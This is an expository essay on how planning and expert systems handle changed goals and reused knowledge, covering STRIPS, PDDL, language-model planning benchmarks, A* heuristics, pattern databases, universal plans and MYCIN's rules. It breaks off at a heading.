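Suppose the three-room robot has stored a plan for the goal "package in A" that consists of two moves, a pick-up, two more moves and a put-down. The whole plan can't achieve the new goal "package in B", because two moves from C end in A or back in C. But STRIPS can reuse the first three steps as a unit to get hold of the package, then plan one move and a put-down.

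The experiments used a model of seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes, which took about 160 formulas to describe. Fikes and colleagues posed five problems in a row, with and without stored plans:

| Problem | Without stored plans (min:s) | With stored plans (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Push two boxes together, then go next door | 3:05 | 3:05 |
| 2. The same with other boxes, starting from next door | 9:42 | 3:54 |
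| 3. Cross one room and open a door into another | 7:03 | 6:34 |
| 4. Push three boxes together, starting from next door | 14:09 | 4:37 |
| 5. Go through several rooms, then push together two pairs of boxes | not solved | 9:13 |

The second problem closely resembled the first, and the stored plan cut the time by 60 per cent. It cut the time by only 7 per cent for the third, which involved no box-pushing. The fifth needed an eleven-step plan, which STRIPS could build only by combining two earlier plans. The designers chose these five problems to demonstrate the method, so the results show where the savings come from but can't establish how large they would be in general.

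A stored plan changes what the program can do in a reasonable time, even though everything in the plan follows from the descriptions of the actions. Two copies of STRIPS with the same state, actions and goal may perform very differently if their users gave them different goals in the past. One copy might solve the fifth problem in nine minutes, and the other might not solve it at all.

Each stored plan also gives STRIPS more add lists to search, so Fikes and colleagues wrote a procedure to discard any plan that another one contained. After five problems, only two plans remained. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, a blog post named after the 1972 paper, dillonzchen claims that that paper's method of generalising plans helped produce state-of-the-art results in the blogger's own 2026 paper.

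### From STRIPS to PDDL

PDDL, the notation the competition committee published in 1998, describes actions much as STRIPS does. An action has a precondition and an effect, and a "not" in the effect replaces the delete list. In PDDL, a fact is ordinarily false if the state doesn't list it, so "package not in C" no longer needs an extra rule about held objects.

The domain file contains the predicates and the three actions. The problem file for the three-room robot could look like this:

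```
(define (problem fetch)
  (:domain three-rooms)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (robot-in a) (package-in c)
         (next a b) (next b a)
         (next b c) (next c b))
  (:goal (package-in a)))
```

To ask for the package to be in B, the user edits the last line and leaves the starting state and the room map above it unchanged.

The format excludes goals outside the domain's vocabulary, such as one involving the red package, and goals about the course of events. A goal in the original PDDL is a condition on the final state, so it can't require anything to happen along the way. Suppose the user wants the robot to inspect room C and come back to A, where it started. A planner given the goal "robot in A" would return an empty plan because the goal is already met.

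A modeller can get around this by adding a predicate "visited" to the domain and having every move record the room it enters. The goal then becomes "robot in A and C visited". The coin puzzle required a similar change in GPS, where the state had to include a count of moves. Both solutions work only because someone has changed the description of the world to suit one goal.

Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed PDDL3, a later version of the language, for the 2006 planning competition. It lets a user state conditions on the whole course of a plan, such as that something must hold always, at some time, at most once or before something else. The inspection of C becomes a line in the problem file requiring the robot to be in C at some time, and the "move" action stays the same.

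PDDL3 also has *preferences*, which are conditions that a plan may violate for a penalty. The user could require the package to be in A and prefer the robot to finish in B. If steps are penalized too, the planner has to weigh a seventh step against the penalty for leaving the robot in A. If the planner supports these additions, users can express many more goals without changing the actions.

### Language models on PDDL tasks

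Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, can also read PDDL files and write plans. They did badly at first, and several studies up to 2025 concluded that the models could not plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reported a large improvement, and a 2026 update added newer models.

They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Some tasks involved stacking as many as 477 blocks. Each model received the domain and problem files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no access to other software. A separate program checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners had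 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task.

The researchers then repeated the test with every meaningful name replaced by a random string, so that "truck" or "drive" became gibberish while the structure of the task stayed the same. The table shows the number of tasks solved:

| Program | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
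| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of eleven tasks is small for a single attempt at each, and it varies widely by domain. The model solved 44 tasks about making sandwiches for children, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 about planetary rovers, compared with 31. It also needed far more computing power than the planners, which ran on one processor core and usually finished within seconds.

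A classical planner uses only the information about trucks in its input files, so disguising the names has no effect on it. A language model can also draw on what it learned about trucks in training, and without that help DeepSeek-R1 solved about 40 per cent fewer tasks. A user who edits the files therefore controls only part of the knowledge a language model uses.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6 per cent. Recognizing the disguised domains can't account for most of its success. In its recorded reasoning, it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone and never identified the other four, but it lost seven tasks in each group, by the figures that Corrêa and colleagues give for each domain. In the blocks domain, it often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom. That strategy avoids the Sussman anomaly and works for any arrangement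 of towers, but it involves some unnecessary moves.

These results are weaker evidence about replaceable goals than they may appear, because the 45 tasks in a domain share their actions but differ in their objects and starting states as well as their goals. A direct test would change only the goal line in the problem file, much as Fikes and Nilsson did with the light switch and the boxes.

Other systems combine a language model with a planner. The language model can help the planner search, or it can write the goal. *Inspire or Predict?* compares the first approach with the planner Fast Downward, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, each working alone. LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023, takes the second approach. A person supplies the domain file and describes the problem in English, the language model translates the description into a problem file, and a classical planner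 solves it.

This lets a user enter a new goal as a sentence, but the planner can't detect some translation errors. Suppose a user standing in B asks for the package to be brought "here", and the model writes (package-in a). The planner will find the six-step plan, a checker will confirm that it reaches the goal in the file, and the robot will take the package to the wrong room. The model also writes the starting state, so misreading the same sentence could change the planner's knowledge as well as its goal.

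## What must be recomputed when the goal changes

Blind search has almost nothing to recompute, because a new goal replaces only the goal test. In the three-room world, a program could save the list of twelve states, with the number of steps from the start to each, and look up later goals in it. That list would work for any goal, but only from the same starting state. Most methods that make search fast enough for larger problems instead estimate the distance from any state to one particular goal.

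### The half of A* that depends on the goal

The standard method of this kind is A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. It keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores next the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting from the starting state to state n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost of getting from n to a goal state. Felner, Korf and colleagues (2007) call the estimate *admissible* if it never exceeds the true cost. With an admissible h, A* is guaranteed to find a cheapest plan. Setting h to zero everywhere is admissible too, and turns A* back into blind search.

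A new goal changes the correct value of h but not g. When the robot is in B holding the package, g is 4 for either goal. With perfect estimates, h is 2 for "package in A" and 1 for "package in B", so f is 6 for the first goal and 5 for the second.

Suppose the user changes the goal from A to B, and the program updates the goal test but keeps the old distances for h. Every state on the way to A still has an f of 6, so A* follows that route to its end, where the goal test fails, and then continues searching. "Package in B" is the ninth or tenth state it examines, depending on how it breaks a tie. It would be the sixth with the correct distances and the sixth or seventh with no estimate, so in this case the old estimate is worse than none. The old estimate also overestimates some distances to the new goal, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal plan, although here it still finds the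 five-step plan.

### Estimates written by hand

The 15-puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square. The usual estimate of the number of moves remaining is the *Manhattan distance*, which is the sum, over all the tiles, of the rows and columns between each tile's present square and its target square. A move shifts one tile by one square, so the estimate is never too high, but it is often too low because the tiles block each other.

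A person had to devise this formula only once, because it takes the target squares as input and so works for any complete arrangement of the tiles. It doesn't work for the goal "tiles 1 and 2 side by side", which gives neither tile a target square. For that goal, a person has to write another estimate, such as the number of squares between the two tiles.

### Tables computed backwards from the goal

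In *Pattern Databases*, Culberson and Schaeffer (1998) computed a better estimate for the 15-puzzle in advance, using a *pattern database*, a table of distances for part of a problem. They chose seven tiles and the empty square, and treated the other eight tiles as identical. Their program worked backwards from the goal and recorded, for every arrangement of the chosen pieces, the fewest moves needed to put them all in their goal positions. Placing all fifteen tiles can't take fewer moves than placing seven of them, so the estimate is admissible.

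There are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 518,918,400 ways to place eight pieces, and each took one byte. Culberson and Schaeffer built two of these tables, each in under an hour on a machine with 128 processors. The "fringe" table covered the right-hand column and the bottom row, and the "corner" table covered most of the bottom two rows. They tested them on 100 standard positions, using IDA*, a version of A* that needs less memory:

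| Estimate | Positions searched, all 100 problems | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 36,302,808,031 | |
| With the fringe table | 105,067,478 | 346-fold |
| With the corner table | 83,125,633 | 437-fold |
| With half of each table | 34,987,894 | 1,038-fold |

The saving in time was much smaller, about twelvefold in the fastest reported version, because looking up a value in a table takes longer than adding up rows and columns.

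Whether the program can reuse the table when the goal changes depends on the puzzle's symmetry. The numbers on the tiles don't affect how they slide. If the new goal has the empty square in the same corner but the tiles in another order, the program can rename the tiles and use the old table. If the empty square belongs in a different corner, the program can reflect the board as well. For any other complete arrangement, it can take the distances to a nearby goal that the table works for and subtract the number of moves between the two goals.

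Culberson and Schaeffer used reflections of this sort, subtracting three or six moves, to get extra estimates for the original goal. The same method extends to new goals. Because no square is more than two moves from a corner, one table can serve every complete arrangement of the tiles, and each estimate loses at most two moves.

The table won't work for a goal such as "tile 15 in the bottom right-hand corner, the rest anywhere". It also counts the moves needed to place the other six tiles and the empty square, so its distances may be far too high. That goal needs its own table, but 240 entries are enough because only the positions of tile 15 and the empty square matter.

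*Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) applied the method to a harder puzzle. Korf's program was the first to find shortest solutions to randomly scrambled cubes, and their median length in his tests was about 18 moves. Each table covered either the eight corner pieces or six of the edge pieces, and CubeRoot, a hobby site, puts their total size at about 80 megabytes. According to a TU Berlin course page, such tables take a lot of computation to build but can then be reused for the same goal state. Because the same turns are available in every position of the cube, a program that renames the pieces can also use the tables for any other complete target pattern, without adjusting their values.

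Korf also proposed that search time is inversely proportional to the size of the tables, so doubling the memory would halve the search time. Grumser (2022) generated nearly a terabyte of tables for a thesis and found that the relation still held.

Tables this large are worth building when many searches share them. Culberson and Schaeffer considered the computation needed to build theirs negligible when spread over all the searches that would use them. They expected the method to help less with the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because each new set of cities is a different problem. A delivery robot given a different kind of goal for each job would also benefit less from such tables.

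### Estimates computed from the action descriptions

HSP and FF, two planners from around 2000, compute their own estimates for any goal the user enters. HSP extracts its estimate from a problem description written in a general planning language, and *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) contrasts it with specialized solvers for sliding tiles and Rubik's cube. FF, described in *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001), uses the same idea and outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 planning competition.

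Both planners simplify the problem by ignoring delete lists, so no fact ever stops being true. In this *relaxed* problem, a robot that moves from room A to room B ends up in both rooms, and a package that it picks up is both in its grip and still on the floor. Plans are easier to find because no step can undo another. The planners use the number of steps in a relaxed plan as the estimate h.

With the goal "package in A", the shortest relaxed plan for the three-room robot is:

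1. Move from A to B. The robot is now in A and B.
2. Move from B to C. The robot is now in all three rooms.
3. Pick up the package in C.
4. Put it down in A, where the robot still is.

For "package in B", only the last step changes, to putting the package down in B. Both relaxed plans have four steps, while the real plans have six and five. The estimate misses the journey back because the relaxed robot never leaves a room. It improves as the robot gets closer to the package:

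| State | Relaxed, goal A | Real, goal A | Relaxed, goal B | Real, goal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in A, package in C | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Robot in B, package in C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Robot in C, package in C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot in C, holding package | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot in B, holding package | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

FF looks for a state with a lower estimate than the current one, searching beyond the neighbouring states if none of them has one. If it used these estimates for "package in B", the first move would lower the estimate from 4 to 3. For "package in A", it would have to look three steps ahead, to the state in which the robot has picked up the package, to find a lower estimate. The estimates are therefore less informative for "package in A", even though the actions and the estimation method are the same for both goals.

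HSP's main estimate calculates a cost for each fact and adds the costs together, even when one step contributes to several facts. For "package in B", it counts the first move twice, once on the way to C and once for being in B, and gives 5, which happens to be correct. For "package in A", it gives 4, so B looks farther away than A even though it is nearer.

Computing the shortest relaxed plan is *NP-hard* (Hoffmann, 2005, *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*), which means that no known method is fast on every case, and most researchers expect that none exists. FF therefore computes a relaxed plan that it can find quickly but that may be longer than necessary. Its estimate can then be too high, and FF doesn't guarantee a shortest plan.

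The relaxed problem can also show that a goal is unachievable, because a goal with no relaxed plan has no real plan either. "Package painted red", for example, has no relaxed plan if no action paints anything. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2003) describes an extension of FF to numerical quantities that gives a state with no relaxed plan an infinite estimate, so that the planner can discard it. However, a goal can have a relaxed plan and still be unachievable. "Package in A and in the robot's grip" has a four-step relaxed plan, although no real state satisfies it.

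When the goal changes, nobody has to write or rebuild anything for FF, but the planner must compute new estimates at each state it evaluates. The guidance is still specific to one goal, though the user no longer has to supply it.

### A response for every state

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed doing much more of the work in advance. An ordinary plan covers one route from one starting state. A *universal plan* gives the next action for every state the robot might find itself in, so the robot can continue even if somebody interferes. For "package in A", a universal plan fits in a small table:

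| Package | Robot in A | Robot in B | Robot in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | stop | stop | stop |
| In B | move to B | pick up | move to B |
| In C | move to B | move to C | pick up |
| Held | put down | move to A | move to B |

If someone carries the package from C to B while the robot is on its way, the robot uses a different row and needs no new plan. But if the goal becomes "package in B", eight of the twelve entries have to change. Schoppers had a planner build the universal plan from the action descriptions, so when the goal changes, the descriptions stay the same but the planner has to run again. The plan library of a belief–desire–intention agent is more selective and stores procedures for particular goals and events.

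Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected to the size of such plans, even if computing them took no effort. A robot with *n* independent yes-or-no sensors can be in 2^*n* situations, which is over a million for 20 sensors. If it also has *a* on-off actuators, there are (2^*a*)^(2^*n*) different universal plans. Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could store one, and found at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g*+*a*) circuits with *g* gates. He concluded that *g* must be on the order of 2^*n* for there to be as many circuits as plans. His formula gives a somewhat smaller number, about 2^*n*/(2*n*), but that still grows exponentially. Limiting the robot to choosing whether to act barely helps.

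Ginsberg's example was to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan needs an action for each. Nils Nilsson had built such a plan, but he had given the robot sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to clear another. Ginsberg was not surprised that a plan was possible with those sensors. They were a form of goal-specific guidance, and the one that measured progress on "fruitcake" would have to be replaced, or at least reset, for another word.

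Ginsberg thought it reasonable to plan for likely contingencies and to use approximate universal plans for tasks such as walking or playing a video game. But he objected to a robot relying on stored responses alone for problems that require thought.

The winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine* printed Ginsberg's article with two replies and his answer to them. Chapman, in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), described a program called Blockhead that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently, and denied that systems of its kind were approximate universal plans. Schoppers argued mainly that real planning problems have structure. Ginsberg's count covers every possible way of assigning actions to situations, and most of those assignments follow no pattern and serve no goal that anyone would have. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) returned to the dispute and noted that complete universal plans are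 trivial to construct if either time or space is unlimited. With unlimited space the robot can store a table, and with unlimited time it can run a planner before every step.

A single rule can cover many goals as well as many states. The twelve entries above follow from one rule: fetch the package if it isn't at its destination, carry it there and put it down. If the destination is a variable, the same rule works for all three rooms. Without such a rule, a table for several goals needs an entry for every combination of state and goal. The simplest version of PDDL allows 20 goals in this world, so a table covering all of them would need 240 entries.

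### One notation, unequal difficulty

A goal that is easy to give to a planner may still be hard to reach. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied how hard planning is when every fact is either true or false. He distinguished the question of whether a problem has any plan (PLANSAT) from the question of whether it has a plan of at most k steps (PLANMIN).

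Both are *PSPACE-complete*, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Most researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete problems, which are the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The result applies to every planner, whether it plans ahead or reacts to events.

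Bylander's proof shows that a goal's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. He translated the workings of a simple computer with limited memory into planning actions, so that carrying out a plan amounts to running the computer. The goal is a single fact, "accept", which becomes true if the computer accepts its input. Any problem in the class can be translated into a planning problem with this single-fact goal. With the same actions and starting state, a single-fact goal that already holds takes no steps.

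Limiting the number of facts in the goal makes planning tractable only if each action also has at most one precondition. Otherwise one goal can expand into many subgoals. Planning is also tractable if actions have no preconditions, or if each action has one effect and no preconditions that require a fact to be false. Few interesting problems meet these restrictions. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (2026) that it is still unknown whether planning is NP-complete when each action has one precondition and one effect.

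These results concern worst cases, which a planner may never encounter. Bylander pointed to evidence that most problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. However, the results do rule out a general guarantee that a planner accepting any goal in its notation will reach each one in reasonable time.

### Some plan or the shortest plan

In the ordinary blocks world, where the table has room for every block, the difficulty of planning depends mainly on how short the plan must be. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, showed that a plan is easy to find if one exists. The robot can put every block on the table and then build the towers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did. No block moves more than twice, and the time to produce the plan grows linearly with the size of the problem. With somewhat more computation, a program can guarantee a plan at most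 twice as long as the shortest, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard.

*Deadlocks* make the shortest plan hard to find. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the user wants A on D and B on C. Each upper block is in the other's way, so one of them must go to the table first. The Sussman anomaly is not a cause of the difficulty, since Gupta and Nau's simple method solves it in three moves. The method moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can, and otherwise moves a block to the table if its final position is there.

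The choice of which block to move to the table can affect the plan's length only when there is more than one deadlock of this kind. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, moving block j to the table breaks three deadlocks, while moving a, d or g breaks only two. But every plan that moves j to the table takes at least sixteen moves, and the best plan takes fifteen. Blocks a, d and g have to go to the table anyway, and moving them also frees j.

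In the blocks world, specifying the goal more fully doesn't make the shortest plan easier to find. Gupta and Nau gave a fast procedure that extends any solvable goal to a complete arrangement of the blocks, and every shortest plan for that arrangement is also a shortest plan for the original goal.

A test of how well a planner handles a new goal must therefore require the same plan quality for the old and new goals. If a planner quickly finds some plan for one tower but has trouble finding the shortest plan for another, the new tower may not be the reason. The planner might have had just as much trouble finding the shortest plan for the first tower.

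Sometimes the goal does determine how much work the planner must do. Gupta and Nau also considered a small table and blocks of different sizes, where no block may rest on a smaller one. The Tower of Hanoi is a problem of this kind. With twenty discs on one peg, moving the smallest disc to another peg takes one move, but moving all twenty takes at least 1,048,575, even if the user would accept a plan that isn't optimal.

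## Whether one knowledge base can serve several purposes

The planners described so far answer every goal with a sequence of actions. People can use the same knowledge for more varied purposes. A doctor who knows that a drug harms children's teeth can use that fact to write a prescription, teach a student, or work out why an adult's teeth are brown. Using a program's *knowledge base*, its stored facts and rules, for such different purposes is harder than giving a planner a new goal.

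### A fact stated once

John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker in his 1958 paper "Programs with Common Sense". He wanted a program that people could improve by telling it things, even if they knew little about how it worked inside. It would hold its facts as sentences in logic and deduce from them what to do.

In McCarthy's example, a person sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), rules about where one can walk or drive, and the goal, want(at(I, airport)). The program would deduce that the first step is to walk to the car. To change the destination, a user would replace the "want" sentence and, if necessary, add a sentence about where the new place is. Unlike in PDDL, the goal has no field of its own, but it is still a single sentence that a user can change.

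McCarthy wanted people to state each fact without regard to how a program would use it. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, looking back in 1986, he gave the example that two objects make a noise when they collide. A program could use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise or to explain a silence, as when someone hears brakes squeal but no crash and infers that the cars missed each other. He had hoped for a general database of common sense that any goal-seeking program could consult, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to make one.

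One obstacle was the search for a strategy. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had divided the problem of AI into two parts. The *epistemological* part is complete when the available facts imply that some strategy will achieve the goal, and the *heuristic* part is finding that strategy. A database can therefore contain every fact a goal requires and still be useless in practice if the program cannot find the strategy. The theorem provers of 1969 could not control their search and ran too slowly, so STRIPS used logic only to reason within a single state.

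The facts were also hard to state for every purpose, partly because of the frame problem. McCarthy's axioms for moving and painting blocks stated what each action leaves unchanged, so if a later user cares about temperature, someone has to add axioms saying that neither action changes it. A database meant to serve unforeseen purposes therefore never has a complete set of these axioms.

Exceptions cause similar trouble. The axiom that birds can fly has to exclude penguins, dead birds and, in McCarthy's example, birds with their feet in concrete. *Nonmonotonic reasoning*, in which a program treats things as normal unless its facts imply otherwise, lets people add exceptions later without rewriting the axiom. McCarthy thought this a considerable advance, but whenever he settled on some axioms, he could still think of situations where they didn't apply. He concluded that "there simply isn't a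 most general context".

### Facts or procedures

Other researchers doubted that knowledge should take the form of neutral statements. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert argued that intelligence depends on using large amounts of varied knowledge procedurally, not on a few general principles. On this view, a program's knowledge lies largely in its procedures, so it doesn't need to state each fact separately.

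The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner later illustrated the difference with human mortality. A programmer can enter a *declarative* statement that all humans are mortal, which the program consults when needed. Or the programmer can write a *procedure* that records that someone is mortal whenever the program learns that they are human. Both lead from "Socrates is human" to "Socrates is mortal". Suppose the program then learns that Zeus is immortal. It can infer from the statement that Zeus isn't human. The procedure doesn't run, because the program hasn't been told that Zeus is human, so the programmer has to write another procedure to draw that inference from the same fact.

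Terry Winograd's 1975 paper set out both sides of what he called the declarative/procedural controversy. He had already built SHRDLU, a program that conversed about toy blocks and moved them around. *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), a blog post about a philosopher's use of the paper, quotes several of its arguments for procedures. Winograd wrote that people most naturally use programs to describe how a robot handles blocks, how to play games, and how to prove theorems in geometry.

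Winograd also pointed to second-order knowledge, which is knowledge about how to use other knowledge. For example, the three-room robot might be advised to check whether it is already holding the package before searching any room. A procedure can express this by putting one line before another. Winograd thought such advice could in theory be expressed declaratively, but that this would be extremely difficult outside a particular process of reasoning. He was looking for a compromise, and in lectures in Tokyo the year before, he had sketched a representation that combined features of earlier ones (Winograd, 1974).

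Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, traced the controversy to the disappointing results of theorem provers, which could handle only trivial tasks. The provers treated all statements alike, whatever their subject, and there seemed to be no way to tell them how to solve a problem. Procedures seemed likely to provide that guidance by tying each piece of knowledge to the occasion for using it. Newell judged the argument largely inconclusive, since any computation needs both statements and procedures. It still had an enormous effect on research. Work on theorem proving nearly stopped, and new programming languages appeared for writing such procedures.

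### A rule from MYCIN

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed it at Stanford in the 1970s, and its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred rules. One of them, slightly shortened, had these conditions:

1. The patient has meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available, with no direct findings from the laboratory.
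3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, there is evidence that the organism is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The numbers are *certainty factors*, which measure how strongly the rule supports each conclusion.

MYCIN uses its rules by *backward chaining*, working back from the question to be answered to the evidence. To recommend a drug, it must determine which organisms may be causing the infection, so it collects the rules with conclusions about that and tries them in turn. It checks the conditions of the rule above in order. To settle whether the infection is bacterial, it looks for rules with conclusions about the type of infection and works through their conditions in the same way. No rule can establish that the patient is an alcoholic, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for that information.

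When several rules support the same organism, MYCIN combines their certainty factors. If one rule gives 0.2 for *E. coli* and another gives 0.4, the total is 0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.52. Each further supporting rule closes part of the remaining gap to 1.

MYCIN could start the same procedure from another question, such as whether the infection is bacterial, with no change to its rules. In this sense its goal was replaceable, but only with questions that its rules could draw conclusions about. McCarthy complained that MYCIN could not express that bacteria are organisms that grow within the body, or represent anything that happens over time.

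He used canning as an example of what rule-based programs generally couldn't reason about. A sealed container is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead, and heat kills bacteria. A program of this type could check the bacteria one at a time if it had a name for each, but it could not conclude that heating the container would sterilize it, because it could not reason about all the bacteria at once.

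William van Melle, also at Stanford, removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept its backward-chaining engine. Others could add their own rules to the result, EMYCIN. One group used it to build PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, and another to build SACON, which advised engineers on analysing structures such as aircraft wings. EMYCIN is an example of method–task separation, like the core of GPS. SACON's success shows that the engine didn't depend on medicine, but because SACON used none of MYCIN's medical rules, it can't show whether those rules would serve a second purpose.

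### Teaching from the diagnostic rules

William Clancey tried to find out whether MYCIN's rules could also be used to teach medical students. His doctoral dissertation, *Transfer of Rule-Based Expertise Through a Tutorial Dialogue* (1979), describes GUIDON, a program that taught by discussing cases. The student played the doctor, asking for information about a patient and proposing diagnoses. GUIDON compared the student's choices with what MYCIN would have done, kept a model of what the student knew, and drew its teaching material from MYCIN's rules.

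Clancey left the medical rules unchanged and put the knowledge about teaching into separate tutoring rules. This meets the test of replacement, since the new purpose required no edits to the old knowledge. But Clancey was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. MYCIN could already explain its advice by displaying the rules behind it, so adding tutoring had seemed a modest step.

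The meningitis rule illustrates why. MYCIN checks the rule's conditions in order, and the fourth, that the patient is over 17, is there to stop the program from going on to ask whether a child is an alcoholic. This condition has nothing to do with the bacteria, but nothing in the rule distinguishes it from the medical ones. A student could easily conclude that alcoholism makes these organisms more likely only in adults.

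The order of the other conditions follows a strategy that the rule doesn't state. MYCIN first establishes that the patient has meningitis, then that the infection is bacterial, and only then considers particular organisms. A doctor would recognize this as narrowing from a broad category to a specific cause, but MYCIN had only the order in which someone had typed the conditions, so GUIDON had no strategy to teach. The rule also leaves out why alcoholics are prone to these infections.

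Wallis and Shortliffe, in a study of how medical programs could explain their advice better, wrote that the programs' rules were designed largely for efficiency and often omitted the causes that experts know. For example, the rule for prescribing carbenicillin with a second type of antibiotic left out the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against a serious infection.

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled writing an essay in 1975, a few months after he joined the project, about why one short rule was hard to understand. The rule kept doctors from prescribing tetracycline to children under about seven, because the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and can permanently stain the teeth.

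Besides that causal fact, the rule contains a judgement that avoiding stained teeth matters more than having this drug available. That is usually sensible, because a doctor can usually choose another antibiotic. But if a child were dying and only tetracycline would work, most people would accept the stains. A program would need the causal fact, not just the rule, to take account of this change in priorities. The difficulty here is in separating knowledge from goals at all, because the designers had built part of the goal into the medical knowledge.

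In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger described a new program for teaching, for which they reworked MYCIN's knowledge and diagnostic strategy. They put the strategy into general rules that referred to no particular disease, such as a rule to consider a broad category before its subtypes. They put the medical knowledge into separate statements about how diseases are classified, which findings suggest them, and which questions should come before others. The link between age and alcoholism could now be a separate statement, and a general rule could make the program ask about age first.

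Clancey then generalized NEOMYCIN into a shell called HERACLES, which kept the diagnostic procedure for use with other subjects. He and his colleagues also began work on GUIDON2, a set of tutoring programs designed for any knowledge base written for HERACLES. The same knowledge base would then support both diagnosis and teaching, and a tutor could discuss the diagnostic strategy.

The repair is evidence that people can separate more than MYCIN's designers did, since the facts about meningitis did not have to include the order of questions. But someone had to reorganize the knowledge base, and Clancey learned what was missing only by trying to use it for teaching. The two purposes were also similar, because GUIDON taught students to do what MYCIN did. Success there gives little reason to expect that the same statements would be enough to design a new antibiotic, for example.

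GUIDON's failure is also limited evidence against reusable knowledge, because MYCIN's designers wanted good advice about infections and had no reason to write down what a student would need. A fairer test of McCarthy's idea would start with people trying to write purpose-neutral facts. Clancey became more cautious about what such people could achieve. In 1993 he wrote that he and his colleagues had thought of a rule's justification in the 1970s as an objective record of why the rule was correct. By then he saw it as an explanation that designers supply after the fact, which helps others interpret and improve the rule but doesn't prove it right.

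### The interaction problem

In 1987 Tom Bylander and B. Chandrasekaran generalized this difficulty, arguing that how people represent knowledge for solving a problem depends strongly on the problem and on the inference strategy they intend to apply to it. Knowledge engineers, who build expert systems, came to call this the *interaction problem*.

The tetracycline case shows how the dependence works. Each of three purposes suggests a different way of writing down the same piece of pharmacology:

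| Purpose | Convenient form |
|---|---|
| Choosing a drug | If the child is under seven, rule out tetracycline |
| Explaining an adult's brown teeth | If the teeth are brown, ask about tetracycline in childhood |
| Designing a safer drug | Tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth |

A program could derive the other two from the last, given enough further facts about when teeth grow, what the stains look like and which outcomes people want to avoid. So the interaction problem doesn't make a shared representation impossible. But the derivation takes time, so the designers of a prescribing program would prefer the first form. They might also never record the chemistry, because their program would give the same advice without it.

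Chandrasekaran proposed building systems from *generic tasks*, basic types of problem solving such as classifying a case or carrying out a routine design. *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems* (online edition 2009) describes each task as having its own forms of knowledge and control strategies. A designer can reuse the form of knowledge for classification in both medicine and engineering. The designer gives up knowledge that is neutral between tasks, but knows what to ask the experts for.

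Bob Wielinga, Guus Schreiber and Joost Breuker, who developed KADS, a European method for building expert systems, accepted a weaker version of the problem. They assumed that the interaction between knowledge and task was limited, so designers could describe most of a subject separately from the tasks and then specify which role each type of fact plays in each task. "Staining of teeth", for example, could serve as a finding when a program explains brown teeth and as a side effect when it chooses a drug. Nicola Guarino went further in 1997 and argued that designers could and should aim for reuse across tasks even when they had only one task in mind.

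These positions differ mainly over how much is lost by ignoring the eventual use. NEOMYCIN fits the weaker version fairly well. Clancey and Letsinger were able to separate the strategy from the medical facts, but they chose types of statement that matter to a diagnostic program, such as which question should come before another.

### The block I'm pushing

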